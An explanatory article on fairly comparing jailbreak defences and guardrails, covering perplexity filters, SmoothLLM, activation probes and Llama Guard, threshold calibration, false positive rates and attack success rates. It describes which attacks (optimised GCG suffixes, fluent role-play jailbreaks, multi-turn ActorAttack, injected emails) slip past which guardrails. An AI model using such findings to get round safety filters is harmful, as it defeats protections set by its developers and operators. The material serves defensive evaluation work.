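# How to compare jailbreak defences and guardrails fairly: data splits, tuning and baselines

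## What is compared when two jailbreak defences are compared

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are role-plays or stories written by people, while others end in a string of odd characters found by an optimisation program. A defence is any measure meant to stop jailbreaks. It can be further training, instructions added to the model's prompt, or a guardrail, which is a separate component that screens the model's inputs or outputs.

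*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak against a model with a guardrail as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces an answer that a judge classes as harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches the answer for certain phrases, or another language model.

Papers that propose a defence usually include a table in which it beats existing methods, called baselines. Each row shows how one method performed at one setting on one set of prompts. Changing the setting or the prompts can change how the methods rank.

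### What there is to tune

The perplexity filter is among the simplest guardrails. It relies on the fact that a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

In an invented example, the four tokens of a prompt have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61, −2.30 and −0.92, with a mean of −1.38, so the prompt's perplexity is exp(1.38), or about 4.0. If the last token is replaced with one of probability 0.0001, the mean falls to −3.45 and the perplexity rises eightfold, to about 32. Because unlikely tokens raise perplexity this much, the perplexity filter works on jailbreaks that end in gibberish.

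Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compare the exponent itself with a threshold T. With T at 2.5, the prompt above passes in its first form (1.38) and fails in its second (3.45). T is the obvious setting to tune, but the model used to compute perplexity also affects the results. Jain and colleagues tried five models, each with T set to the highest value found among a set of plain harmful requests, and the filter wrongly flagged between 3% and 11% of ordinary instructions, depending on the model. When they checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens, the share rose from 6% to 16% for one model, Guanaco. The share also depends on which harmless prompts are used, since code, web addresses and mathematics tend to have high perplexity, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025)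 points out.

A trained classifier has far more adjustable parts, because it learns its weights from labelled examples. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained several, from a random forest that uses only single words as features to fine-tuned versions of the language models BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, fitted logistic regressions to a language model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. For such a classifier, the developer chooses the training data, the layer and token position at which to read the activations, and a threshold on the classifier's score.

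Another approach uses a language model as the classifier and tunes it by changing the wording of the prompt. Llama Guard, a model from Meta, has both learned weights and an editable prompt that lists the forbidden categories. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) measured how much the prompt matters on a test set built around the categories of OpenAI's moderation service. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's service scored 0.856. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and a few examples. Llama Guard's weights were the same throughout, so which guardrail ranks higher depends on which prompt a paper reports.

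SmoothLLM requires no training. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed that jailbreaks ending in optimised characters stop working when a few characters change. Their defence makes N copies of the incoming prompt, randomly alters q% of the characters in each, runs every copy through the model and checks each answer with a judge. If the share of harmful answers exceeds a margin γ (normally one half), the defence classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. Either way, it returns one of the answers that agree with its classification. The settings to choose are N, q, γ and the kind of alteration, which can be inserting characters, swapping scattered ones or overwriting a continuous patch.

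SmoothLLM's results depend heavily on these settings. One optimised attack on the model Vicuna succeeded 98% of the time with no defence. With two copies and q at 10%, it succeeded 14% of the time under swapping and 40% under patching. With more than six copies and swapping, the rate fell below 1%. The defence can also make the model less useful for ordinary tasks. With q at 5% and 20 copies, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 77.4% to 71.9%. On another benchmark, Robey and colleagues could recover most of this kind of loss by requiring a unanimous vote before treating a prompt as a jailbreak, and otherwise answering the original prompt. A paper that uses SmoothLLM as a baseline has to choose one combination of settings, and its SmoothLLM results apply only to that combination.

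### Data for learning, for choosing and for measuring

Building and testing a defence takes up to four kinds of data. Developers fit the defence's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose among versions, for example between two layers or two prompts. They use a calibration set, usually of harmless prompts, only to set the threshold. They use the test set only to measure the finished defence.

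Not every defence needs all of them. A perplexity filter has no training set of its own, because it uses a language model already trained for other purposes, but someone still has to choose its threshold. A fine-tuned classifier can use all four.

In a standard division, Zizzo and colleagues put 80% of each of their main datasets into training and 20% into testing, used a fifth of the training part for validation, and removed duplicates within and across datasets. Removing duplicates helps prevent contamination, where test prompts or near copies of them are also in the training data and the defence may simply have memorised them. They also kept whole datasets aside as out-of-distribution data, which comes from a source or attack type that played no part in building the defence. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which studies the related problem of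 attacks that extract a model's hidden instructions, applies the same idea to attack types. In each round, one family of attacks is left out of training and validation and used only for testing.

All of this applies only to defences that the researchers train themselves. Zizzo and colleagues note that their data split is meaningless for the guardrails they took ready-made. A downloaded or commercial guardrail may have been trained on any public dataset, including the ones in the test.

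Why insist on separate data for choosing and for measuring? Because the best score out of several is partly luck. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a guardrail, each of which truly catches 80% of malicious prompts, and tries them all on 100 prompts. Chance alone moves each result by about 4 points either way. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will on average read about 87%. On fresh prompts the winner goes back to 80%. (Versions tested on the same prompts tend to err together, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it has the same sign.)

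Fomin's experiments show how much such choices can affect reported results. Reading the activations at the last token of the user's message gave 43% accuracy on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 71% on the llmail dataset. Another token position gave 65% on HarmBench and 29% on llmail. Someone who picked the better position for each test set could report 65% and 71%, even though neither position achieves both. Fomin used the same position for every test set.

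The distortion can also favour a baseline. Microsoft's Azure moderation service returns a whole-number severity grade from 0 to 6, so Inan and colleagues needed a cut-off for it. They tried every value from 1 to 6 and kept the one with the highest average precision on the dataset in question. This gave Azure its best score on that data, probably a little higher than it would get on other data.

### Counts, rates and thresholds

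Imagine two guardrails, A and B, each tested on 100 malicious and 1,000 harmless prompts at two thresholds. The counts are invented.

| Guardrail and threshold | Malicious prompts flagged | Harmless prompts blocked | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high threshold | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% | 86% | 0.71 |
| A, low threshold | 85 | 100 | 85% | 10% | 46% | 0.60 |
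| B, high threshold | 50 | 10 | 50% | 1% | 83% | 0.63 |
| B, low threshold | 75 | 100 | 75% | 10% | 43% | 0.55 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or true positive rate, is the share of malicious prompts that the guardrail flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, so for A at the high threshold it is 60 out of 70. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It equals twice the number of correctly flagged prompts, divided by that doubled number plus the number of errors, so for A at the same threshold it is 120 / (120 + 10 + 40), or 0.71. F1 also changes with the ratio of malicious to harmless prompts in the test set.

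Lowering the threshold makes a guardrail flag more jailbreaks and more harmless prompts. For guardrail A, the detection rate rises by 25 percentage points, but ten times as many harmless prompts are blocked. The threshold determines both the false positive rate (FPR) and the detection rate, and each pair of these rates is called an operating point.

In this example, A is the better guardrail at both false positive rates. But a paper that ran B at its low threshold and A at its high one could report that B detects 75% of attacks and A only 60%. With the thresholds swapped, a paper could report that B has a higher F1 score than A, 0.63 to 0.60. Both reports would be accurate, but neither the detection rates nor the F1 scores alone are enough to rank the guardrails.

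Zizzo and colleagues found something close to this when they tested the model Vicuna-13b. They measured how often it refused malicious prompts on its own, and how often it caught them when a guardrail-style prompt told it to vet each request. Vetting raised detection from 64% to 85%, but their precision figures and 9,543 harmless test prompts imply that it also raised the false positive rate from about 5% to about 36%. Few people would deploy a chatbot that rejects a third of harmless prompts, whatever its detection rate.

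One way round the problem is to summarise all thresholds at once. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against FPR, and it equals the chance that a randomly drawn malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If straight lines join the points in the table, A has an AUC of about 0.90 and B about 0.85, which ranks them correctly. But about 0.83 of A's 0.90 comes from FPRs above 10%, so the AUC is of little use to an operator who cannot tolerate that many false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve, which Inan and colleagues used, also summarises all thresholds, but uses precision in place of FPR.

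Computing either area under the curve requires a score, but some guardrails return only a verdict. Zizzo and colleagues leave the AUC blank for 8 of their 15 defences. The blank for the perplexity filter was avoidable, because perplexity is itself a score. The blank for Llama Guard's successor may also have been avoidable, because Inan and colleagues get a score for the original Llama Guard from the probability of the first token in its verdict.

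The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the guardrail, so the ASR can be well below the share of malicious prompts that the guardrail misses. If A at its high threshold lets through 40 of 100 attacks, each with a different goal, and the model refuses 30 of those 40, the ASR is 10%.

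The number of attempts is part of the definition of an attack success rate (ASR). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out the simplest case, where every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. If $p$ is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Comparing an ASR over 90 attempts with one over a single attempt is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, an analogy from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They say ASRs should be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the measurements, including the judge's decisions, are valid.

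ASR also carries no information about harmless prompts. A defence that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

### Four views of a fair comparison

Researchers have drawn different rules from all this:

- Each defence should run with the settings its own authors gave it, because with other settings it is no longer the defence they proposed.
- All defences should run at the same false positive rate, because otherwise the comparison rewards whichever one blocks more.
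- The test prompts should come from sources that none of the defences were built on, because success on familiar data may not carry over.
- Each defence should face attacks designed with knowledge of it, because real attackers will adapt.

Few papers follow only one of these rules. Zizzo and colleagues used the perplexity threshold from the original implementation and also tested on unseen datasets. Jain and colleagues let the attacker optimise against the perplexity filter, and Robey and colleagues ran an adapted attack on SmoothLLM. Fomin tested on unseen sources, matched false positive rates for some competitors, ran others at their native operating points, and described adaptive attacks as a complementary check. But the rules sometimes conflict. A perplexity filter that keeps its original threshold has whatever false positive rate that threshold produces, so matching another defence's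 rate means changing the threshold.

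## The view that each defence should run with its authors' settings

People who download a guardrail usually run it without changing its settings. Under the simplest rule for a fair comparison, evaluators do the same and run each defence with the threshold, prompt, scoring model and other settings that its authors published.

The main argument for the rule is that many comparisons appear in papers that propose a new defence, and the people who set up the baselines in such a paper gain if the baselines do badly. Even if they don't cheat, they will naturally spend more time on their own method than on someone else's. The choice of settings can greatly change the result. When Robey and colleagues tried different settings for SmoothLLM, a defence that votes over altered copies of a prompt, the success rate of one attack ranged from 40% to below 1%. Requiring the published configuration stops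 evaluators from picking settings that make a baseline look weak, and lets other teams repeat the comparison without guessing which settings were used.

Following the rule also means testing what people actually install. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, applied it to six defences that an operator can wrap around a model on a single workstation. They accepted only defences with public code or a fully specified reference configuration, so that they could run each one as deployed. SmoothLLM in its default configuration seemed to do harm, since 38 of 100 jailbreaks succeeded against Microsoft's model Phi-4 with the defence and 24 without it. Tuning SmoothLLM before the test might have hidden this result, which an operator would want to know. The evidence is thin, though, because in the same study Phi-4's rate dropped to 11% behind a perplexity filter that never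 raised an alarm. Differences of this size may therefore come from variation between runs.

An evaluator who edits a defence can also get results that don't apply to any actual product. Zizzo and colleagues adapted their vetting prompt, which made Vicuna reject about a third of harmless prompts, from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. They added directives to cover the attacks in their tests, and the finished policy forbids, among other things, any message that contains code. Their accuracy and detection figures imply that this guardrail blocked more than 60% of harmless prompts in their out-of-distribution data. They disclose the adaptation by labelling the method "inspired" by NeMo and printing the whole prompt, but their figures don't show how NVIDIA's own prompt would have done.

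### When the published settings are incomplete

Keeping to published settings assumes that they exist and work. One of the six defences that Pratap and colleagues tested is a monitor meant to detect harmful intent that builds up over several turns of a conversation. The published framework had no formula for adding up the evidence from each turn, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a standard one. Their version flagged 12% of the successful jailbreaks, whereas the monitor's developers had reported a defence success rate of 93% on a benchmark of decomposed requests. The two tests differed in both the formula and the conversations, so either could explain the gap.

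Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HSF*, had a different problem with a baseline called SPD, which uses the model's output scores to detect jailbreaks. They could not reproduce its original classifier, so they substituted another type. They also tested GCG, the best-known attack that appends an optimised string to a request. In their table, GCG succeeds 100% of the time against Llama 2 with SPD, compared with 38% against the undefended model. SPD only blocks prompts, so it should not make an attack succeed more often. The 100% probably counts prompts that passed the detector, whether or not the model then gave a harmful answer.

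General fairness rules do not necessarily settle how each defence should be set internally. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares 15 defences under explicit rules, but these concern the attacker's query budget and the selection of whole defences and combinations of them.

The rule also applies only to the baselines, because a newly proposed defence has no published settings and its authors can choose them freely. Qian and colleagues' own defence, HSF, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the last *k* tokens of the prompt. They report its results for every *k* from 1 to 8, on the same attacks that they use in their main comparison. For Llama 2 the main comparison uses *k* = 7, where an attack called ReNeLLM never succeeds; at each of the other seven values it succeeds between 21% and 31% of the time. For Mistral, the other model in the main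 table, the reported row matches *k* = 3, where ReNeLLM succeeds 8% of the time, compared with 62% at *k* = 7. The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing *k*. By contrast, Qian and colleagues ran the perplexity filter, one of their baselines, with a single threshold that they took from earlier work.

### The AdvBench maximum

According to Zizzo and colleagues, who followed the original implementation, Jain and colleagues set that threshold to the maximum over AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests written as ordinary sentences with no jailbreak around them. Zizzo and colleagues recomputed the maximum with GPT-2 as the scoring model. Qian and colleagues also used the AdvBench maximum, with the chat version of Llama 2, and credited the rule to another defence paper, *SafeDecoding*. Wang and colleagues scored prompts with Llama-2-7b and instead took the maximum over the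 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a later benchmark.

These studies use the same procedure to find the threshold but arrive at different thresholds. All three used what can fairly be called a published setting, yet their filters behaved very differently. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to zero on Mistral and from 38% to zero on Llama 2. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it let 62% of GCG prompts through and only lowered the success rate on Llama 3 from 13% to 10%. The two teams generated their GCG prompts separately and against different models, so the filter's settings may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who saw only "perplexity filter (default)" in both tables would expect closer results.

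The case for setting a threshold from harmful requests is that the filter is meant to detect the odd string attached to a request, while the model's safety training is supposed to deal with the request itself. Qian and colleagues justify a threshold at the AdvBench maximum on the grounds that no plain AdvBench request will then set off the filter. Anything that does set it off must score as more unusual than every plain request on the list. The rule is also easy to apply, since it needs no harmless prompts and involves no judgement.

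The price is that the rule does nothing to control the false positive rate. Suppose, generously, that harmless prompts had the same spread of perplexity as the *n* requests that set the threshold. A new harmless prompt would then be as likely as any of the others to be the highest of the *n* + 1, so the chance of a false alarm would be

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

That is about 0.2% with AdvBench's roughly 500 requests and about 1% with JailbreakBench's 100. Real users' prompts are more varied than these requests, so the true rate can be much higher. The maximum is also fragile, because a single oddly worded request on the list can raise the threshold for everything else. Adding requests can raise the threshold but never lower it.

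Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed a different perplexity detector in 2023. According to Pratap and colleagues, nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, but a threshold alone also flagged too many harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two features, the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Their harmless data included 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, according to Zizzo and colleagues. Such a classifier must be trained on harmless examples, whereas the AdvBench maximum is calculated without them.

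An evaluator who wants to run the perplexity filter with its authors' settings therefore has to choose between two sets of authors. Qian and colleagues cite Alon and Kamfonas for the method and the scoring model, but leave out the two-feature classifier and take the threshold from *SafeDecoding*.

### Testing on the requests that set the threshold

Overlap between a defence's data and the test data usually raises the defence's score, but here it can only lower it. The filter's threshold is the highest perplexity in AdvBench, so the filter is certain to miss any plain AdvBench request, and it loses points if the test counts such requests as malicious.

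Qian and colleagues report plain AdvBench requests in a separate column. On Mistral, 77% of these requests succeed both with no defence and with the perplexity filter. The filter could not block any of them, so the two figures had to match, apart from any random variation in the model's answers, and the result is not a finding about perplexity. The six jailbreak attacks in the same table also start from 100 AdvBench requests, but the text that each attack adds can push a prompt over the filter's threshold.

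The effect is smaller in Zizzo and colleagues' test set. They list 512 plain AdvBench requests among their malicious data and put a fifth of each dataset into testing, so the filter is certain to miss roughly 100 of the 1,844 malicious test prompts. This lowers its highest possible detection rate by between 5 and 6 percentage points. Its actual rate was 9.1%, so these misses explain only a small part of its poor performance.

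### The false positive rates behind the published scores

Zizzo and colleagues chart false positives dataset by dataset, but for the perplexity filter their summary tables give only accuracy, F1, detection rate and precision. The filter's overall FPR follows by arithmetic. On the main test set, with 1,844 malicious and 9,543 harmless prompts, its detection rate was 0.091 and its precision 0.153:

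1. Malicious prompts flagged: 0.091 × 1,844 ≈ 168.
2. All prompts flagged: 168 / 0.153 ≈ 1,098.
3. Harmless prompts blocked: 1,098 − 168 = 930.
4. FPR: 930 / 9,543 ≈ 9.7%.

The out-of-distribution data has 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts. The published precision there is 0.001, which is too heavily rounded to divide by, so the calculation has to start from the accuracy of 0.824:

1. Prompts classified correctly: 0.824 × 10,703 ≈ 8,819.
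2. Malicious prompts flagged: 0.003 × 376 ≈ 1.
3. Harmless prompts allowed: 8,819 − 1 = 8,818.
4. Harmless prompts blocked: 10,327 − 8,818 = 1,509.
5. FPR: 1,509 / 10,327 ≈ 14.6%.

| | Main test set | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts flagged | 168 of 1,844 | 1 of 376 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 930 of 9,543 | 1,509 of 10,327 |
| Detection rate | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| FPR (by arithmetic) | 9.7% | 14.6% |

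Rounding in the published figures changes either FPR by only about 0.1 percentage points. Zizzo and colleagues' scores for the two sets combined imply an FPR of 12.2%, and adding up the counts in the table gives 12.3%. This check is useful because the published tables contain at least one error. They list the same scores for Azure's service on both sets, but those scores are arithmetically possible only for the out-of-distribution set.

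The filter blocked a larger share of harmless prompts than of malicious ones on both sets. On the main set, it did slightly worse than a guardrail that blocks one prompt in ten at random. On the out-of-distribution set, it was almost 50 times as likely to block a harmless prompt as a malicious one.

### Two separate faults

It is tempting to put all of this down to a bad threshold, but two different things went wrong, and they need different remedies.

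The false alarms come from using a threshold on data unlike the data used to set it. If the harmless prompts had resembled AdvBench requests in perplexity, the FPR would have been near 0.2%, but the actual rates were about 50 and 70 times that. Jain and colleagues had run into this problem with the same kind of threshold before Zizzo and colleagues did. The rule does not always produce many false alarms. When Wang and colleagues measured FPR on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, their perplexity filter had the lowest rate of the 13 guardrail versions they ranked. Those prompts are probably close in style to the JailbreakBench requests used to set the filter's threshold.

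Setting the threshold on harmless prompts like those in the test would fix this fault, and evaluators must do so anyway if all defences are to share one FPR. If most GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000, a higher threshold could remove many of the false alarms and still catch most GCG attacks, the kind the filter was built to detect. Zizzo and colleagues note that the filter has only a threshold to set, needs no training and adapts easily to new settings. Holding the threshold fixed leaves this advantage out of the comparison.

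The detection rate is also low because Jain and colleagues' filter looks for garbled text, but Zizzo and colleagues scored it on finding harmful intent. They list 520 GCG prompts among their malicious data, so about 104 should have gone into the main test set. A filter that caught all of those and no other malicious prompts would have had a detection rate of 6%. Most of the remaining malicious prompts are fluent requests, role-plays and instructions, to which a language model should not assign low probability. The out-of-distribution data contains no collection of optimised strings. Its malicious prompts come from two collections of role-play jailbreaks, a list of plain malicious instructions and a log of real conversations with a chatbot.

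Changing the threshold does not fix that mismatch. It helps to report each type of attack separately, as Qian and colleagues do, so that readers can see which attacks a defence stops. In their table, the perplexity filter stops GCG completely on both models but has no effect on the other five jailbreak attacks.

Averages over attack types hide this, and not only for perplexity filters. Wang and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with character swapping at 10%, one of the settings that Robey and colleagues had tested, and averaged its results over nine attacks. The average attack success rate was 30.3% with SmoothLLM, the worst of all the guardrails, and 23.7% with no guardrail. The entire excess came from ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation and succeeded 89% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23% without. Excluding ActorAttack, the averages were 23.0% with SmoothLLM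 and 23.8% without. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG, the kind of attack it was designed for, from 13% to 2%.

Testing a filter on every kind of jailbreak is defensible, because an operator has to cope with all of them and should know if the filter catches only one. But such a test measures whether the filter would protect a system on its own, whereas Jain and colleagues, like Alon and Kamfonas, had proposed a filter for spotting garbled text. Pratap and colleagues note that Alon and Kamfonas had themselves warned that their method fails on jailbreaks written by people. An evaluator who uses the authors' settings should also keep to their stated scope, or at least report the results inside and outside it separately.

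### When no threshold would help

The filter that flagged nothing for Phi-4 was part of a larger test. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, with no garbled strings, from more than 40 public sources. They scored them in windows of ten tokens at five thresholds. With six target models, this gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of these, although the jailbreak succeeded in 346.

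The result is weaker than the figure of 3,000 makes it look, because it rests on only 100 prompts. A perplexity filter uses a reference model to score each prompt, so the score is the same whichever of the six models the prompt is meant for. A prompt that stays under the lowest threshold also stays under the other four. None of the 100 prompts crossed the lowest threshold. By the method that Pratap and colleagues use for their confidence intervals, zero out of 100 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3.7%.

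Other details of Pratap and colleagues' test call for some caution. They describe Alon and Kamfonas's detector, which has a perplexity threshold near 1,000 and a two-feature classifier, but they ran a detector based on token ratios, with thresholds from 2 to 10. They count 803 records as filtered by this heuristic even though no score crossed a threshold, and they do not explain the discrepancy. They also write that no threshold could separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, because the jailbreaks score at or below the level of harmless prompts, but they report no scores for harmless prompts. The results at the five thresholds they tested do not by themselves rule out that another threshold would work.

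The counts from Zizzo and colleagues fill much of that gap, because raising the threshold can only remove prompts from the flagged set. On the out-of-distribution data, the filter caught 1 of 376 malicious prompts while blocking 14.6% of harmless ones. At any higher threshold, with a lower FPR, it would have caught at most that one prompt. To catch more, it would have had to block an even larger share of harmless prompts, and 14.6% is already more than most operators would accept. No usable threshold therefore exists for that data when GPT-2 scores whole prompts, though another scoring model, or checking the prompt in windows, might do better.

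This filter would be a weak baseline on fluent jailbreaks with either the authors' threshold or a carefully recalibrated one. Beating it on such prompts therefore shows very little, however fairly the threshold was set.

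## The view that all defences should be set to the same false positive rate

Adjusting a defence's threshold to catch more attacks also makes it block more harmless prompts, so some researchers compare detection rates only at the same false positive rate. They choose what share of harmless prompts every defence may block, set each threshold to match, and then count the attacks that each defence catches.

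In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested QGuard, a guardrail that asks a model several yes-or-no questions about each prompt. It blocked all of their jailbreaks but also nearly 100% of harmless prompts, so they left it out of their main comparison. A less obvious case comes from their own guardrail, which grades both how malicious and how benign a prompt is. When they removed the benign grade, the share of jailbreaks that got through fell from 2.5% to 1.2%. That would look like an improvement if they had not also measured the false positive rate (FPR), which rose from 1.9% to 29.3%.

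Operators have to make the same choice in practice. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly refuse 10,000 of them at an FPR of 1%, and 500 at 0.05%. Its operator decides how many wrong refusals to tolerate, then wants the guardrail that stops the most attacks within that limit. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) make this argument about detectors of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as an email. Harmless traffic greatly outweighs attacks, so even a small FPR produces many false alarms. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

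The rule also makes comparisons with baselines fairer, because researchers cannot allow their own new defence a higher false positive rate than the baselines.

### Setting the thresholds

The procedure needs a set of harmless prompts that no method has trained on, divided into a calibration set and a test set.

1. Score all *n* calibration prompts with every method.
2. Choose a rank *k* so that *k*/(*n* + 1) is the target FPR. For a target of 1% and 1,000 prompts, *k* is 10.
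3. Set each method's threshold at its own *k*-th highest score, and block anything that scores higher.
4. Freeze the thresholds.
5. Measure each method's FPR on the harmless test prompts and its detection rate on the malicious ones, and report both.

Only the order of the scores matters, so the procedure works equally well for perplexities, classifier probabilities and grades from 0 to 100.

The threshold will not hit the target exactly, because it depends on which harmless prompts happened to be in the calibration set. The size of the error follows from a standard result about ranked random numbers. For any harmless prompt, let *u* be the share of all harmless prompts that score higher. If the prompt is a random draw and no scores tie, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold is the *k*-th highest of *n* scores, so its *u* is the *k*-th smallest of *n* such random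 numbers, and this *u* is the true FPR. It follows a Beta distribution:

$$\mathrm{FPR} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n-k+1), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{k\,(n-k+1)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}$$

| Calibration prompts (*n*) | Rank (*k*) | Mean FPR | Range that holds 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.005% to 0.3% |
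| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.16% |

The first row is easy to check. The true FPR exceeds 3% only if all 100 calibration prompts fall among the lowest-scoring 97% of harmless prompts, and the chance of that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Two guardrails with thresholds set for a 1% FPR on 100 prompts could easily have true FPRs of 0.4% and 2%, a fivefold difference. With 1,000 prompts and *k* = 10, the standard deviation of the true FPR is 0.3 percentage points. The relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√*k*, so a target ten times lower needs ten times as many prompts for the same relative precision.

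The formula also shows that the perplexity filter's false alarms came from a change in the kind of prompt rather than bad luck. The filter's threshold was set at the maximum perplexity in AdvBench, so *k* = 1 and *n* is around 520, which gives a mean FPR of 0.2% and a 95th percentile of about 0.6%. If Zizzo and colleagues' harmless prompts had the same distribution of perplexity as AdvBench, the chance of an FPR above 9.7%, the lower of the two rates implied by their results, would have been about 1 in 10²³.

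*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) builds this kind of calibration into a two-stage detector. The first stage samples several answers from the protected model and blocks the prompt if most of them are refusals. The second estimates how sharply the refusal rate changes when the prompt's numerical representation shifts slightly, and blocks the prompt if the change exceeds a threshold. Only the second stage is adjustable, so its threshold has to account for the harmless prompts that the first stage blocks. With 1,000 harmless validation prompts and a target false positive rate of 5%, the detector may block 50. If the first stage blocks 12, the second may block 38 of the rest, so the threshold is set at the 39th highest value among them.

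Hu and colleagues also set the perplexity filter to a 5% false positive rate, and in their tests it caught every GCG prompt. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold from harmful requests, 62% of GCG prompts got through. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Hu and colleagues' rates include refusals by the protected model. Still, Hu and colleagues' result suggests that the filter can catch the attacks it was designed for when its threshold is set on ordinary traffic.

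### A lead that disappears

Fomin's comparison of his activation-based classifier, or probe, with PromptGuard 2, a small text classifier from Meta, illustrates why matching false positive rates matters. At its default threshold of 0.5, the probe detects 71.2% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard 2 detects 48.5%. But the probe also blocks 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. When Fomin raises the probe's threshold so that it also blocks 0.4% of harmless prompts, it detects only 20.4% of jailbreaks.

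He did the same for two other baselines, Llama Guard and a Llama model prompted to judge each request. The table also covers plain harmful requests and indirect attacks, which reach the model through emails, tool outputs or other external material.

| FPR of both methods | Baseline | Jailbreaks: probe / baseline | Indirect attacks: probe / baseline | Harmful requests: probe / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
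| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 20.4% / 48.5% | 20.5% / 37.3% | 45.8% / 36.7% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard | 55.6% / 28.9% | 60.4% / 27.4% | 63.9% / 97.4% |
| 4.4% | Llama as judge | 62.7% / 60.0% | 64.9% / 7.1% | 67.0% / 85.8% |

These figures contradict part of the paper's introduction, which claims that the probe outperforms all three baselines on indirect attacks at matched FPR. The probe beats Llama Guard and the judge by wide margins, but PromptGuard 2 detects almost twice as many indirect attacks as the probe. The gap is larger on attempts to extract secrets such as a password, where PromptGuard 2 detects 100% and the probe detects 11.5% at 0.4% FPR.

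Fomin's result shows that PromptGuard 2 is the better jailbreak detector for an operator who can't accept a false positive rate above 0.4%, but not that it is better at every rate. Fomin lowered the probe's false positive rate to match PromptGuard 2's, but did not raise PromptGuard 2's to match the probe's 4.4%. At 4.4%, the probe detects 62.7% of jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2 would detect at least 48.5% with a looser threshold, and its detection rate could be well above or below 62.7%.

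Fomin set the matched thresholds on the same harmless prompts that he used for evaluation, so the false positive rates agree by construction. The five harmless sources hold about 40,900 prompts, and 0.4% of them is about 164. If the prompts behave like independent draws from one population, the Beta formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the reversal. With only 100 prompts, setting thresholds this way could have hidden a large error. Jacob and colleagues did the same and later wrote that they should have used validation data to set their thresholds.

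### Which harmless prompts?

Even a large calibration set only sets the FPR for prompts like those in it. At the default threshold, Fomin's probe blocks 0.4% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, and 17.4% of emails from the Enron corpus. Its overall FPR is 6.8%, but it would be about 3.4% without the emails, which make up a quarter of the harmless prompts and about 63% of the false alarms. Setting another method's FPR to 6.8% therefore matches it to a figure that depends on the share of emails among the harmless prompts.

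Thresholds are just as unstable across datasets. Fomin found that the probe's best threshold by F1 score ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. The share of malicious prompts explains part of this range. In one of the two datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, 95% of the prompts are malicious, so blocking nearly everything gives a high F1. But only 37% of the prompts in the other are malicious, so the same score evidently means different things on different datasets.

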